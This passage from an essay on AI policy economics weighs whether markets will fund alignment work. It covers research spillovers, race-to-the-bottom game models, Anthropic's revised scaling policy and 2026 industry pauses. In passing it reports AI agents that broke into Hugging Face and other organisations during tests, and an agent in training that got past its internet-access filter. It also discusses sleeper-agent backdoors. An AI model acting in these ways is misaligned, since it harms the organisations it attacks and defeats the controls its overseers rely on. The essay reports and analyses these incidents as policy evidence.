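| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers publish a risk framework and follow it | Only the work that a developer puts in its own framework |
| California's SB 813 | Offers protection from lawsuits to developers that meet an accredited body's standards | No, developers choose whether to take part |
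| California's AB 1405, as introduced | Makes AI auditors register and follow rules of conduct | No, the duties fall on auditors |
| Connecticut's pilot scheme | Lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates help a company in court but don't fully protect it | No, certification is an advantage in court |
| The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk | Yes, for the audit |

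Connecticut's approach avoids part of the problem with Ball's legal protection. A certified company there could still lose a lawsuit, so it would have some financial reason to take precautions beyond those the certificate required. The FRONTIER Act would go furthest, because a developer could not decline the audit, though it would typically still choose and pay the auditor.

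## Research results that competitors can copy

Alignment research can benefit people who didn't pay for it, which economists call a spillover. A company counts only its own share of that benefit when it decides how much research to fund. The argument's third premise, that the company paying for alignment work keeps enough of the gain to justify the cost, therefore depends on how much of the gain goes to its competitors.

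### Why companies underpay for knowledge

Two economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out the theory around 1960. Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) dealt with research that advances knowledge without aiming at a particular product. Much of the value of this research lies in helping other researchers, who may work for a competitor, and the company that paid for it may have no product that can use the results. Nelson thought companies with many different products were better placed to support it. By that reasoning, Google, which can put a better model into its search engine, email and phones, has more to gain from basic alignment research than a start-up that sells one chatbot.

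Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why an inventor can't simply sell knowledge. A buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for nothing. Using knowledge also tends to reveal it, and employees take what they know to their next job. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal withstands great heat. To collect the full value of the discovery, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance, everyone who tested related metals because of the discovery, and everyone who benefited from those tests. A patent law that allowed this would be impossibly complicated.

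Even a perfect patent would leave a conflict between sharing knowledge and rewarding its production. Letting another person use existing knowledge costs almost nothing, so it ought to be free, but then nobody would earn anything by producing it. Arrow concluded that a free market will invest too little in research, especially basic research, and that the government or another body not guided by profit should finance it.

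Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $60 million to each of five developers. Its total value would be $300 million, so developing it would leave the five $200 million better off overall. But if the others can copy it, a developer that pays for it alone loses $40 million while its four rivals gain $60 million each. Each developer would therefore rather wait for another to pay, and the method doesn't get developed.

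The five developers could split the cost at $20 million each, and Nelson suggested that industries set up cooperative laboratories for this purpose. Two developers could even fund the research by themselves, each paying $50 million and coming out $10 million ahead. But each developer would prefer to be one of the three that pay nothing, so the agreement may never form.

Secrecy could make the research profitable for one developer. If keeping the method to itself let that developer take $50 million of profit from its rivals, the method would be worth $110 million to it, so it would fund the $100 million research and come out $10 million ahead. But its rivals would lose $50 million, leaving the five companies together $40 million worse off than if nobody had done the research, and only one company's models would have improved.

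### What "advantage" means

Rosenblatt and AE Studio promise that alignment will bring a competitive advantage. But publishing an alignment method improves everyone's models, including Chinese ones, so its sponsor gains little lead. Keeping the method secret can give the sponsor a lead, but it leaves other developers' systems as dangerous as before. If Anthropic had secretly known how to stop agents from escaping their tests, OpenAI's agents would still have gotten into Hugging Face.

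A second version of AE Studio's essay, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, uses solar power as its analogy instead of the F-16. AE Studio attributes the fall in the price of solar power, from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 today, to sustained research spending. It expects alignment research to work the same way, with each organisation's contribution speeding up progress for the entire field.

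That describes a spillover well, but it is a poor argument for a national lead. Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and China now makes most of the world's solar panels. AE Studio also cites Georgetown, Texas, a conservative city that chose renewable power in 2015 because it was cheaper. Georgetown could benefit from cheap panels no matter who made them, but an American panel manufacturer could not.

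The two claims are consistent only if "advantage" means an advantage over people who don't use the method. An industry that shares its alignment research may well build better products than one that doesn't. But the United States would gain on China only if American companies used the results sooner or more skilfully than Chinese companies did. Rosenblatt's own proposal makes this harder, because he wants publicly funded projects to share partial results openly.

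He might reply that some copying is welcome, because AE Studio also counts unaligned AI as a threat to American sovereignty. On that view, a Chinese laboratory that adopts an American method for preventing deception makes Americans safer, even if it also ends up with a better rival product. This is a reasonable argument for funding alignment research, but it also supports giving the results away.

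### How RLHF and constitutional AI spread

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, together published an influential early version of RLHF in 2017. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT then gave competitors something close to a recipe, including the number of prompts at each step and a way to reduce the drop in standard test scores that RLHF caused. In 2023, Meta described using RLHF for its Llama 2 models, and the Chinese company Alibaba did the same for its Qwen models. AE Studio says that virtually all the major developers now use RLHF, or a variant in which an AI model supplies the feedback, because they need it to compete. When competitors all use the technique, it no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others.

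OpenAI still benefited from RLHF. It used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and rivals spent the following months catching up. In testimony to Congress about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Fist (2025) reported that people used ChatGPT 5 billion times in March 2025, compared with just over 800 million for DeepSeek's free app. Many things contributed to that lead, but public knowledge of RLHF didn't eliminate it.

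RLHF also avoided the dilemma because it cost so little compared with the improvement it made. If the method in the example cost $10 million instead of $100 million, any of the five developers would pay for it alone, even if the others copied it. The dilemma arises when research costs more than any one company expects to gain from it, and RLHF's success is little evidence that companies would fund such research.

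Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, is a more recent test. The developer writes a list of principles, and the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replace human judgments of which answer is less harmful. Two years later, DeepSeek's researchers said in their technical report on V3, one of the models that made the company famous, that they had used the approach. They had V3 vote on answers to questions that a program can't mark, and reported that this markedly improved its results on tests that require subjective judgment.

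DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, used an American alignment method, Anthropic's constitutional AI, to make a better product, which supports the first premise and undermines the promise of a lasting lead. But DeepSeek could use the method without adopting Anthropic's principles. Fist says DeepSeek's chatbot tended to suppress information on certain topics and amplify propaganda that Beijing uses against its critics. Constitutional AI may not have caused this behaviour, but a developer that wanted it could write it into the principles. An alignment method makes a model more obedient to whoever trains it, so copying one makes other people safer only if the trainer's aims are good.

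### Why a company might pay anyway

Some libertarians reject the whole theory. Kealey (2013), in *The Case against Public Science*, objects that Nelson's and Arrow's papers were purely theoretical. According to the editors' introduction to his essay, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, his main reason for denying that research is a public good is that others can't use the results effectively without a similar investment of their own. Reason's *Who Should Pay for Science?* explains that a company has to employ active scientists to keep up with published science, so even a company that mainly wants to copy must support some original work.

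In AI, a developer that reads about a new interpretability method still needs engineers who can make it work on a different model and enough computing power to run it. Fist quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

The cost of copying does not necessarily help the sponsor, though. If each of the four rivals had to spend $45 million to make the method work, their gains would fall from $60 million to $15 million each, but the sponsor would still lose $40 million. The sponsor would benefit only if copying took its rivals long enough for it to win some of their customers. In April 2025 Fist estimated that DeepSeek's most impressive models were about eight months behind the best American ones. If a published alignment method took that long to copy, the sponsor would need to make at least $40 million from its eight-month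 head start to break even. That is plausible for a method that makes coding agents visibly better, but much less plausible for one that detects a rare kind of deception.

A laboratory can benefit in other ways from research that competitors can copy. Arrow noted that researchers work partly for rewards other than money, and a laboratory that lets them publish can offer them a reputation in their field. Openness may also win trust, as it may have done for Volvo when it shared its seat belt design. Researchers who have developed one method will also find it easier to understand the next one that a competitor publishes.

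Safety research, unlike most inventions, may also benefit its sponsor when competitors copy it, because their agents then behave better. A drug company gains nothing when a competitor's drug improves, but a disaster at one AI developer could frighten customers away from all of them or bring new laws that bind the whole industry. If making each of its four rivals safer saved the sponsor $5 million, it would recover $20 million of its $40 million loss. The rest would have to come from the head start and the recruits.

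Together, these returns might persuade a company to fund a method that looks unprofitable by Arrow's reasoning, but no one has measured them for alignment research. They are probably smallest for work far from any product, where a head start wins few customers.

*A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counters Kealey with the examples of American agriculture, where government-funded applied research had enormous payoffs, and medicine, where private companies develop nearly all new drugs but rely heavily on publicly funded research. Nelson himself changed his mind about part of the theory. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he calls it simplistic to treat public support for university research as merely a response to market failure. He had come to see technological progress as a process in which many people try competing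 ideas and build on one another's successes and mistakes. That process goes faster when they can all use the underlying science, so he still opposed patents on basic findings, although he admitted he had been wrong to think the law forbade them. A patent on an interpretability technique would bring its owner some income, but it would also let the owner decide who else could use the technique to study models.

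### The argument for public money

The Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, has applied this economics to AI. Its co-founder Caleb Watney testified to the House science committee in October 2023. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) addressed the objection that companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, answering that the total matters less than what the money buys. Companies naturally put less effort into a general understanding of how models make decisions than into finding commercial applications. They also tend to publicise the tests that make their own models look best, so customers and officials struggle to compare models.

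He proposed four priorities for federal research money:

- interpretability, with an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project
- defensive cybersecurity, including better protection of models against theft
- tests that measure what models can do in realistic conditions
- techniques for training models without exposing private data

CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* likewise names interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as research that offers any one company limited short-term returns. Watney also suggested that the government share costs with companies and philanthropists. OpenAI had started a $1 million grant programme for defensive cybersecurity, which he thought was far too small to influence research. The National Science Foundation could enlarge it by bringing in other funders, while still drawing on OpenAI's expertise.

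In the example with five developers, a $41 million grant to one of them would be enough. That developer would spend $59 million of its own money on a method worth $60 million to it, and the government could require it to publish the result, which would give the other four $240 million of benefit. Requiring every developer to do the research separately would cost $500 million for the same $300 million of total benefit. Spillovers are therefore a reason for the government to subsidize the research once and have the results shared, an approach that suits people who dislike mandates.

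But this reasoning applies only to discovering a method. If the method slows a model down, a company may not use it even if the government shares it freely, and a research grant won't change that. Requiring companies to use a known method doesn't duplicate research, so the spillover argument isn't an objection to a mandate. Watney didn't present research as a substitute for rules either. He told the committee that "governance is downstream of technological feasibility", meaning that the standards a government can set depend on what researchers have made possible.

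Fist, his colleague, made a more competitive version of the argument in 2025, saying that the world is more likely to choose American models if they are more reliable than foreign ones. He wanted the government to offer prizes for open AI models and for work on their reliability, and to pay only for successful results that the winners released openly. The government could limit the competitions to American developers, but people in any country could use the released results. Some of the research would still favour the United States. For example, a method for finding hidden backdoors would help American companies check Chinese models even if DeepSeek's engineers had also read the paper.

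The tech right is divided on public funding. Rosenblatt accepts the case for it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2026) wants the federal government to invest directly in American researchers and to support new, mission-driven research organisations, which could reasonably include alignment laboratories. Kealey's libertarian argument, if correct, would count against federal grants for alignment as much as against grants for any other science.

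A reader of AE Studio's essay asked whether officials could tell real alignment work from capability research relabelled to collect a subsidy. Ren and colleagues' results had already raised that risk. Arrow had worried about something similar in military research, where the government paid contractors' costs whatever they produced. Prizes would avoid paying for failure, but someone would still have to write the test for awarding them.

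## Competition between AI firms and the pressure to cut safety work

A government grant can pay for discovering an alignment method, but a company that then uses the method may lose weeks to a competitor that doesn't. The argument's fourth premise is that such competition won't lead companies to put speed ahead of alignment work. Critics expect race dynamics, in which each company gains by cutting safety work, although all would be better off if none did.

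### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out a model that economists writing about AI races still cite. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

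A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All of them then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives

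s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if μ/(en) is greater than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because when teams differ widely in capability, skimping on precautions seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

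| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These figures aren't forecasts, and they are high because, with μ at 1, a team with no capability that takes no precautions can match the most capable team operating at complete safety. If μ is 4 and e is 0.5, teams that know only their own capability cause a disaster less than 5% of the time. With those values, five teams are slightly safer than two (a 4.0% chance of disaster against 4.7%), because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

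Surprisingly, knowing more about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has to cut precautions to have a chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them too. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's level of safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a small lead leaves room for very little safety.

In the model, safety precautions always lower a team's score, an assumption Rosenblatt denies. If the alignment tax were negative, precautions would raise the score, so every team would choose complete safety and there would be no race to the bottom.

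### A game with two firms

A simpler game shows how large the alignment tax has to be before firms race. Two firms compete for a market worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and each chooses to be careful or fast. The chance of a disaster, which leaves both with nothing, is 2% if the winner was careful and 10% if the winner was fast. If both firms make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time.

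Two careful firms can each expect 0.5 × 0.98 × 100, or 49. A fast firm facing a careful one expects 0.8 × 0.90 × 100, or 72. The full set of payoffs to one firm is:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 49 | 19.6 |
| Firm is fast | 72 | 45 |

A firm does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. So both race, and each ends up with 45 instead of 49, while the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies in July.

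Now suppose that careful work improves the product, so a fast firm beats a careful one only 40% of the time. Against a careful rival, a firm gets 49 from care, compared with 36 from speed. Against a fast rival, it gets 58.8 from care, compared with 45 from speed. Both firms therefore choose care without a law requiring it.

Being careful remains the better choice until the fast firm wins about 54% of its contests with careful ones, so firms will tolerate a small alignment tax. The fourth premise therefore depends on whether a given piece of safety work pushes the fast firm's win rate above that threshold. Training a model to follow instructions doesn't, since customers prefer the result, but holding a finished model back for six months of extra testing probably does.

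The game gives the loser nothing, which exaggerates the pressure to race, because the second-best AI company can still be very valuable. If second place is worth 80, a firm that expects its rival to be careful gets 88.2 by being careful and 87.7 by racing, so it stays careful. If it expects its rival to race, it gets 81 by racing and only 77.2 by being careful, so it races. The firms can therefore settle into both being careful or both racing, and a firm will choose to be careful only if it is at least 88% confident that its rival will do the same. If second place is worth 90, it needs to be only 24% confident. The loss from coming second is the commercial form of Armstrong and colleagues' enmity, and a firm that loses less has less reason to take risks.

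The game's most serious omission is harm to outsiders. Suppose a disaster would do 5,000 units of harm to people outside the two firms. When both firms race, the expected harm to outsiders rises from 100 to 500, but the firms together lose only 8.

Outsiders would still be at risk if both firms chose care. Suppose one careful firm could cut its risk of disaster from 2% to 1% with an extra precaution that lowered its chance of winning from 50% to 49%. The firm's payoff would fall from 49 to 48.5, so it would not take the precaution, even though doing so would reduce outsiders' expected losses by about 25. Ending the race between firms would not make them account for the harm they could do to everyone else.

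### What makes restraint easier

Three researchers then at OpenAI examined how competitors could avoid such a race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think many AI companies would like to be more careful than competition allows. They identify five conditions that make it easier for competitors to be careful together, each of which corresponds to something in the two-firm game:

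- Each firm trusts the other to be careful.
- Both gain a lot when both are careful (the 49).
- A firm loses little by being careful alone (the 19.6).
- A firm gains little by racing against a careful rival (the 72).
- Both do badly when both race (the 45).

Customers, courts and regulators can all change these numbers. If buyers avoid careless developers, for example, the 72 falls. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together have made carelessness expensive. This weakens the argument that older industries prove markets produce safe products, since those industries are subject to a good deal of law.

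Self-regulation has a mixed record. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. Ball's proposed system of private governance would also have government backing, but developers could decline to join.

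Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not matter much in AI. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. RLHF's spread from OpenAI to its competitors fits that pattern. If it is typical, companies have less reason to hurry, and the pessimistic models overstate the danger.

### When danger itself slows firms down

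In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily in the background. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge can handle.

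Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Suppose that racing, instead of keeping pace with safety, adds 30 percentage points a year to a firm's own profit growth and takes 20 points from its rival's. If both race, each grows 10 points faster. In the simplest version of the model, where the hazard doesn't depend on how far ahead of safety the firms are, the result depends on that yearly hazard:

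- Below 10%, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown, because either would do better by racing.
- Between 10% and 30%, they may race for ever or they may both keep pace with safety.
- Above 30%, endless racing by both breaks down, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

This qualifies the earlier result in the tech right's favour. Profit-seeking companies can restrain themselves without a law if they fear enough for their own survival. But in this example they would still race at a yearly hazard of 9%. In the middle range, both would earn more if both slowed down, but neither can achieve that alone. The firms are also restrained only by the risk of disasters that would ruin them. The risk of an agent damaging a hospital's network would hardly affect their decision if its developer would remain solvent.

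Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing a rival's capability. If a firm can hide a new AI model until release, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating on a slowdown more tempting. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing such models earlier. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability made things worse, but their teams could use the knowledge only to decide how many precautions to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also speed up when a rival does, and the prospect of that response deters both from speeding up first. Real companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis seems closer to their situation.

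Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three developers during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and presents them as illustrations, so the difference between the two cases is more informative than the exact figures.

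The developers hurry because each wants to win the commercial prize and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan finds that the prize explains 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when that chance is 25%. Both figures are averages, because the prize's share depends on which of these two causes one removes first. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

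Gan's most uncomfortable result for the tech right is that raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6% if they keep racing. The market could therefore pay for five times as much computing power for safety research and still leave most of the danger. Gan assumes that the extra computing power would make safety research only about 1.6 times as fast. The speedup might be much larger if AI systems learn to do alignment research well.

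When rivals can copy research, companies have less incentive to pay for it, but in the model they also have less reason to race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it helps foreign competitors.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will add as its models become more dangerous. The policy once included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant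 lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's decision to make its willingness to pause depend on the size of its lead is the clearest evidence for the race account. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader's safety depends on the same thing. The change doesn't show that Anthropic dropped any particular test or safeguard, but a company that expected customers to reward it for pausing wouldn't need a lead to pause.

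Anthropic has given a reason for not slowing down that is unrelated to profit. BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026) quotes a post in which the company said that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, but that a slowdown that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe. The argument is reasonable, and any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make it. In the model's terms, a company that fears what its rivals would do with a powerful AI has high enmity, so its concern for the world can give it another reason to race.

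In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first (quoted in Askell et al.). In 2026 the two companies were instead competing for the same business customers.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work later in the year. After OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, it suspended training aimed at deployment for two weeks. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment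 and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

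No law required these pauses, and they used up time that each company could have spent on its next model. They are good evidence that firms will sometimes make sacrifices for safety without being forced to, as is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. They also show a weakness in the two-firm game, where each firm must choose either care or speed for the whole contest. Suppose a short pause cuts a firm's chance of beating a fast rival from 50% to 48%, but gives it time to reduce the risk of disaster from 10% to 2%. Its payoff rises from 45 to 47, so it should pause. If the pause cut its chance of winning below about 46%, it should not.

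The episodes fit that reasoning. The August pauses lasted weeks and followed incidents the public already knew about. Anthropic's abandoned pledge had no fixed limit, so keeping it could have cost far more.

Some of the year's other delays were involuntary. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had also been forced to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it because of officials' concerns. By August, both companies therefore knew that the government might intervene if they did nothing, so their pauses, though voluntary, were not made in a market free of state influence.

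### "Pacing the Frontier"

OpenAI and Anthropic had been asking for help in slowing down since June. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes a memo in which Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, including slowing development when necessary.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures at first, and Fudenberg and Koh put the total at 1,386 by September. Willison lists Pachocki, Dario Amodei and Amodei's Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among the signatories. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They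 asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions for controlling the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

The letter supports the race account because the signatories include people who decide how fast these companies move. It isn't conclusive, since executives who blame competition for their speed are also excusing it, and signing a request for future tools required little of them. The letter also concerns the speed of development and doesn't address whether companies had cut their safety budgets. A company could spend more on alignment every year while its models improved faster than its researchers could study them.

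### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the strategy behind Anthropic. He and his co-founders wanted to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, and so make safety something AI companies compete on. He calls this a "race to the top", and it is close to what Sacks and Zuckerberg say the market already produces. But Amodei had come to believe that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the improvement of their models so that prevention could keep up. He wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and make the risks worse.

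According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for alignment. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
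2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic adopted the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Askell and colleagues would expect a visible commitment by one company to make another more willing to reciprocate. But admitting evaluators slows a company only a little. The second step would slow companies much more, and the replies to it were vaguer. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would protect customers from a dangerous model,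 but it wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the developer would still be training and testing the model. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

Zuckerberg thought an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's delay of a model as an example of responsible conduct. If his account is accurate, the delay is another case of a company voluntarily bearing a commercial cost for safety. Meta also has an interest in opposing a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, and a company behind them must move faster than they do to catch up.

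The motives of AI leaders who call for a slowdown also deserve suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A common limit on speed could protect its position. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The competitive pressure may be real even if the people complaining about it would profit from a slowdown.

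A single company can slow down without anyone's permission, as Sacks said, but doing so alone achieves the least and harms the company the most. An agreement among competitors is harder because antitrust law restricts what they can agree to. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". President Trump rejected a slowdown, so the companies could not count on that support.

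### Since October

The companies have continued to compete while asking for limits on competition. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of its September pause. Six leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, committing to safety controls and audits. But Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and lets each company develop as fast as it likes, so in his model it doesn't slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies take better precautions while developing at the same speed.

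In November Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, divides Amodei's proposals into five principles. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a wider effort to pace the frontier, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

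A legal speed limit would be a mandate in the strict sense. Anthropic's chief executive proposed one after he had spent years trying to make safety profitable and his main competitor had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. He may hope to protect his company's lead, as Karpf's criticism implies. But if he expected customers to reward the more careful company, he would have less reason to want a law that made its rivals careful too.

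## Whether rivalry with China makes alignment a strategic asset

Competition between companies can crowd out safety work that takes time. The argument's fifth premise is that competition between countries encourages such work, because a government that wants to beat China will pay for AI it can trust. Judd Rosenblatt has made this case in two essays for the *Wall Street Journal*, but the essays contradict each other about what China is doing.

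### The military argument

In *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (2025), Rosenblatt and Cameron Berg, a research director at AE Studio, complain that the Pentagon is buying "raw AI firepower" without a comparable investment in steering and securing it. Much of their concern is about sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date, sets off hidden behaviour. They warn that hackers working for China, who have already broken into American telephone networks and targeted critical infrastructure, could also exploit weaknesses in military AI.

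Rivalry with China is a better argument for alignment than the commercial one. A retailer would be happy with an agent that failed once in 10,000 orders, but an enemy would look for the one situation in which a military agent fails and then recreate it. Armed forces have to worry about the worst case as well as the average, and ordinary exercises won't reveal a trigger that only the enemy knows. They therefore have a reason to pay for the part of alignment that customers can't observe.

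Some of the essay's evidence concerns theft rather than alignment. Rosenblatt and Berg cite a former Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets while working for Beijing, and who had pleaded not guilty. Alignment research does nothing to stop such a theft, and a well-aligned model would still be well aligned after a spy stole it.

As Rosenblatt does elsewhere, they ask for direct federal funding of neglected research and for alignment requirements on federal land. They also want major Defense Department contracts to require companies to devote computing power to interpretability, reliable shutdown procedures and the removal of sleeper agents. They call this a "mandate", but it is a purchasing condition, since a company can turn the contract down.

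They want the government involved because, they argue, private laboratories work on commercial performance and leave critical security problems unsolved. They compare alignment to cryptography and other fields in which "market incentives misalign with defense needs". They see rivalry with China as a reason for Washington to fund alignment work that customers won't pay for.

### The F-16 analogy

Rosenblatt and Berg say the F-16 became the most successful fighter in history because of its strict design constraints. This is plausible, since the plane's lightness made it agile, and RLHF likewise made models more useful. But requiring an agent to stop and ask permission makes it safer and slower, so the F-16 example doesn't show that constraints improve performance in general.

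Another feature of the F-16 suits Rosenblatt's case better. Its designers made the airframe slightly unstable so that it could turn quickly, and a computer makes constant small corrections to keep it flying. They could not have used such an agile design without a control system they trusted. Alignment could likewise let an army use AI that would otherwise be too dangerous to deploy.

The F-16 analogy fails on testing, though. The faults in a bad flight computer soon show up, but a sleeper agent passes its tests until the trigger appears. The Air Force could also fly the F-16's prototype against a competing design, the YF-17, before deciding which to buy, and no such contest exists for hidden misalignment. The Air Force paid for both prototypes, so the F-16 is still a good precedent for the contract requirements in the essay.

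### What China's AI fund buys

Rosenblatt and Berg say that "China is moving systematically" while American procurement treats alignment as an afterthought. Their evidence is an $8.2 billion state investment fund, a phrase in Chinese policy about "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, and Chinese military strategists' emphasis on keeping systems under operational command, which almost any army would share.

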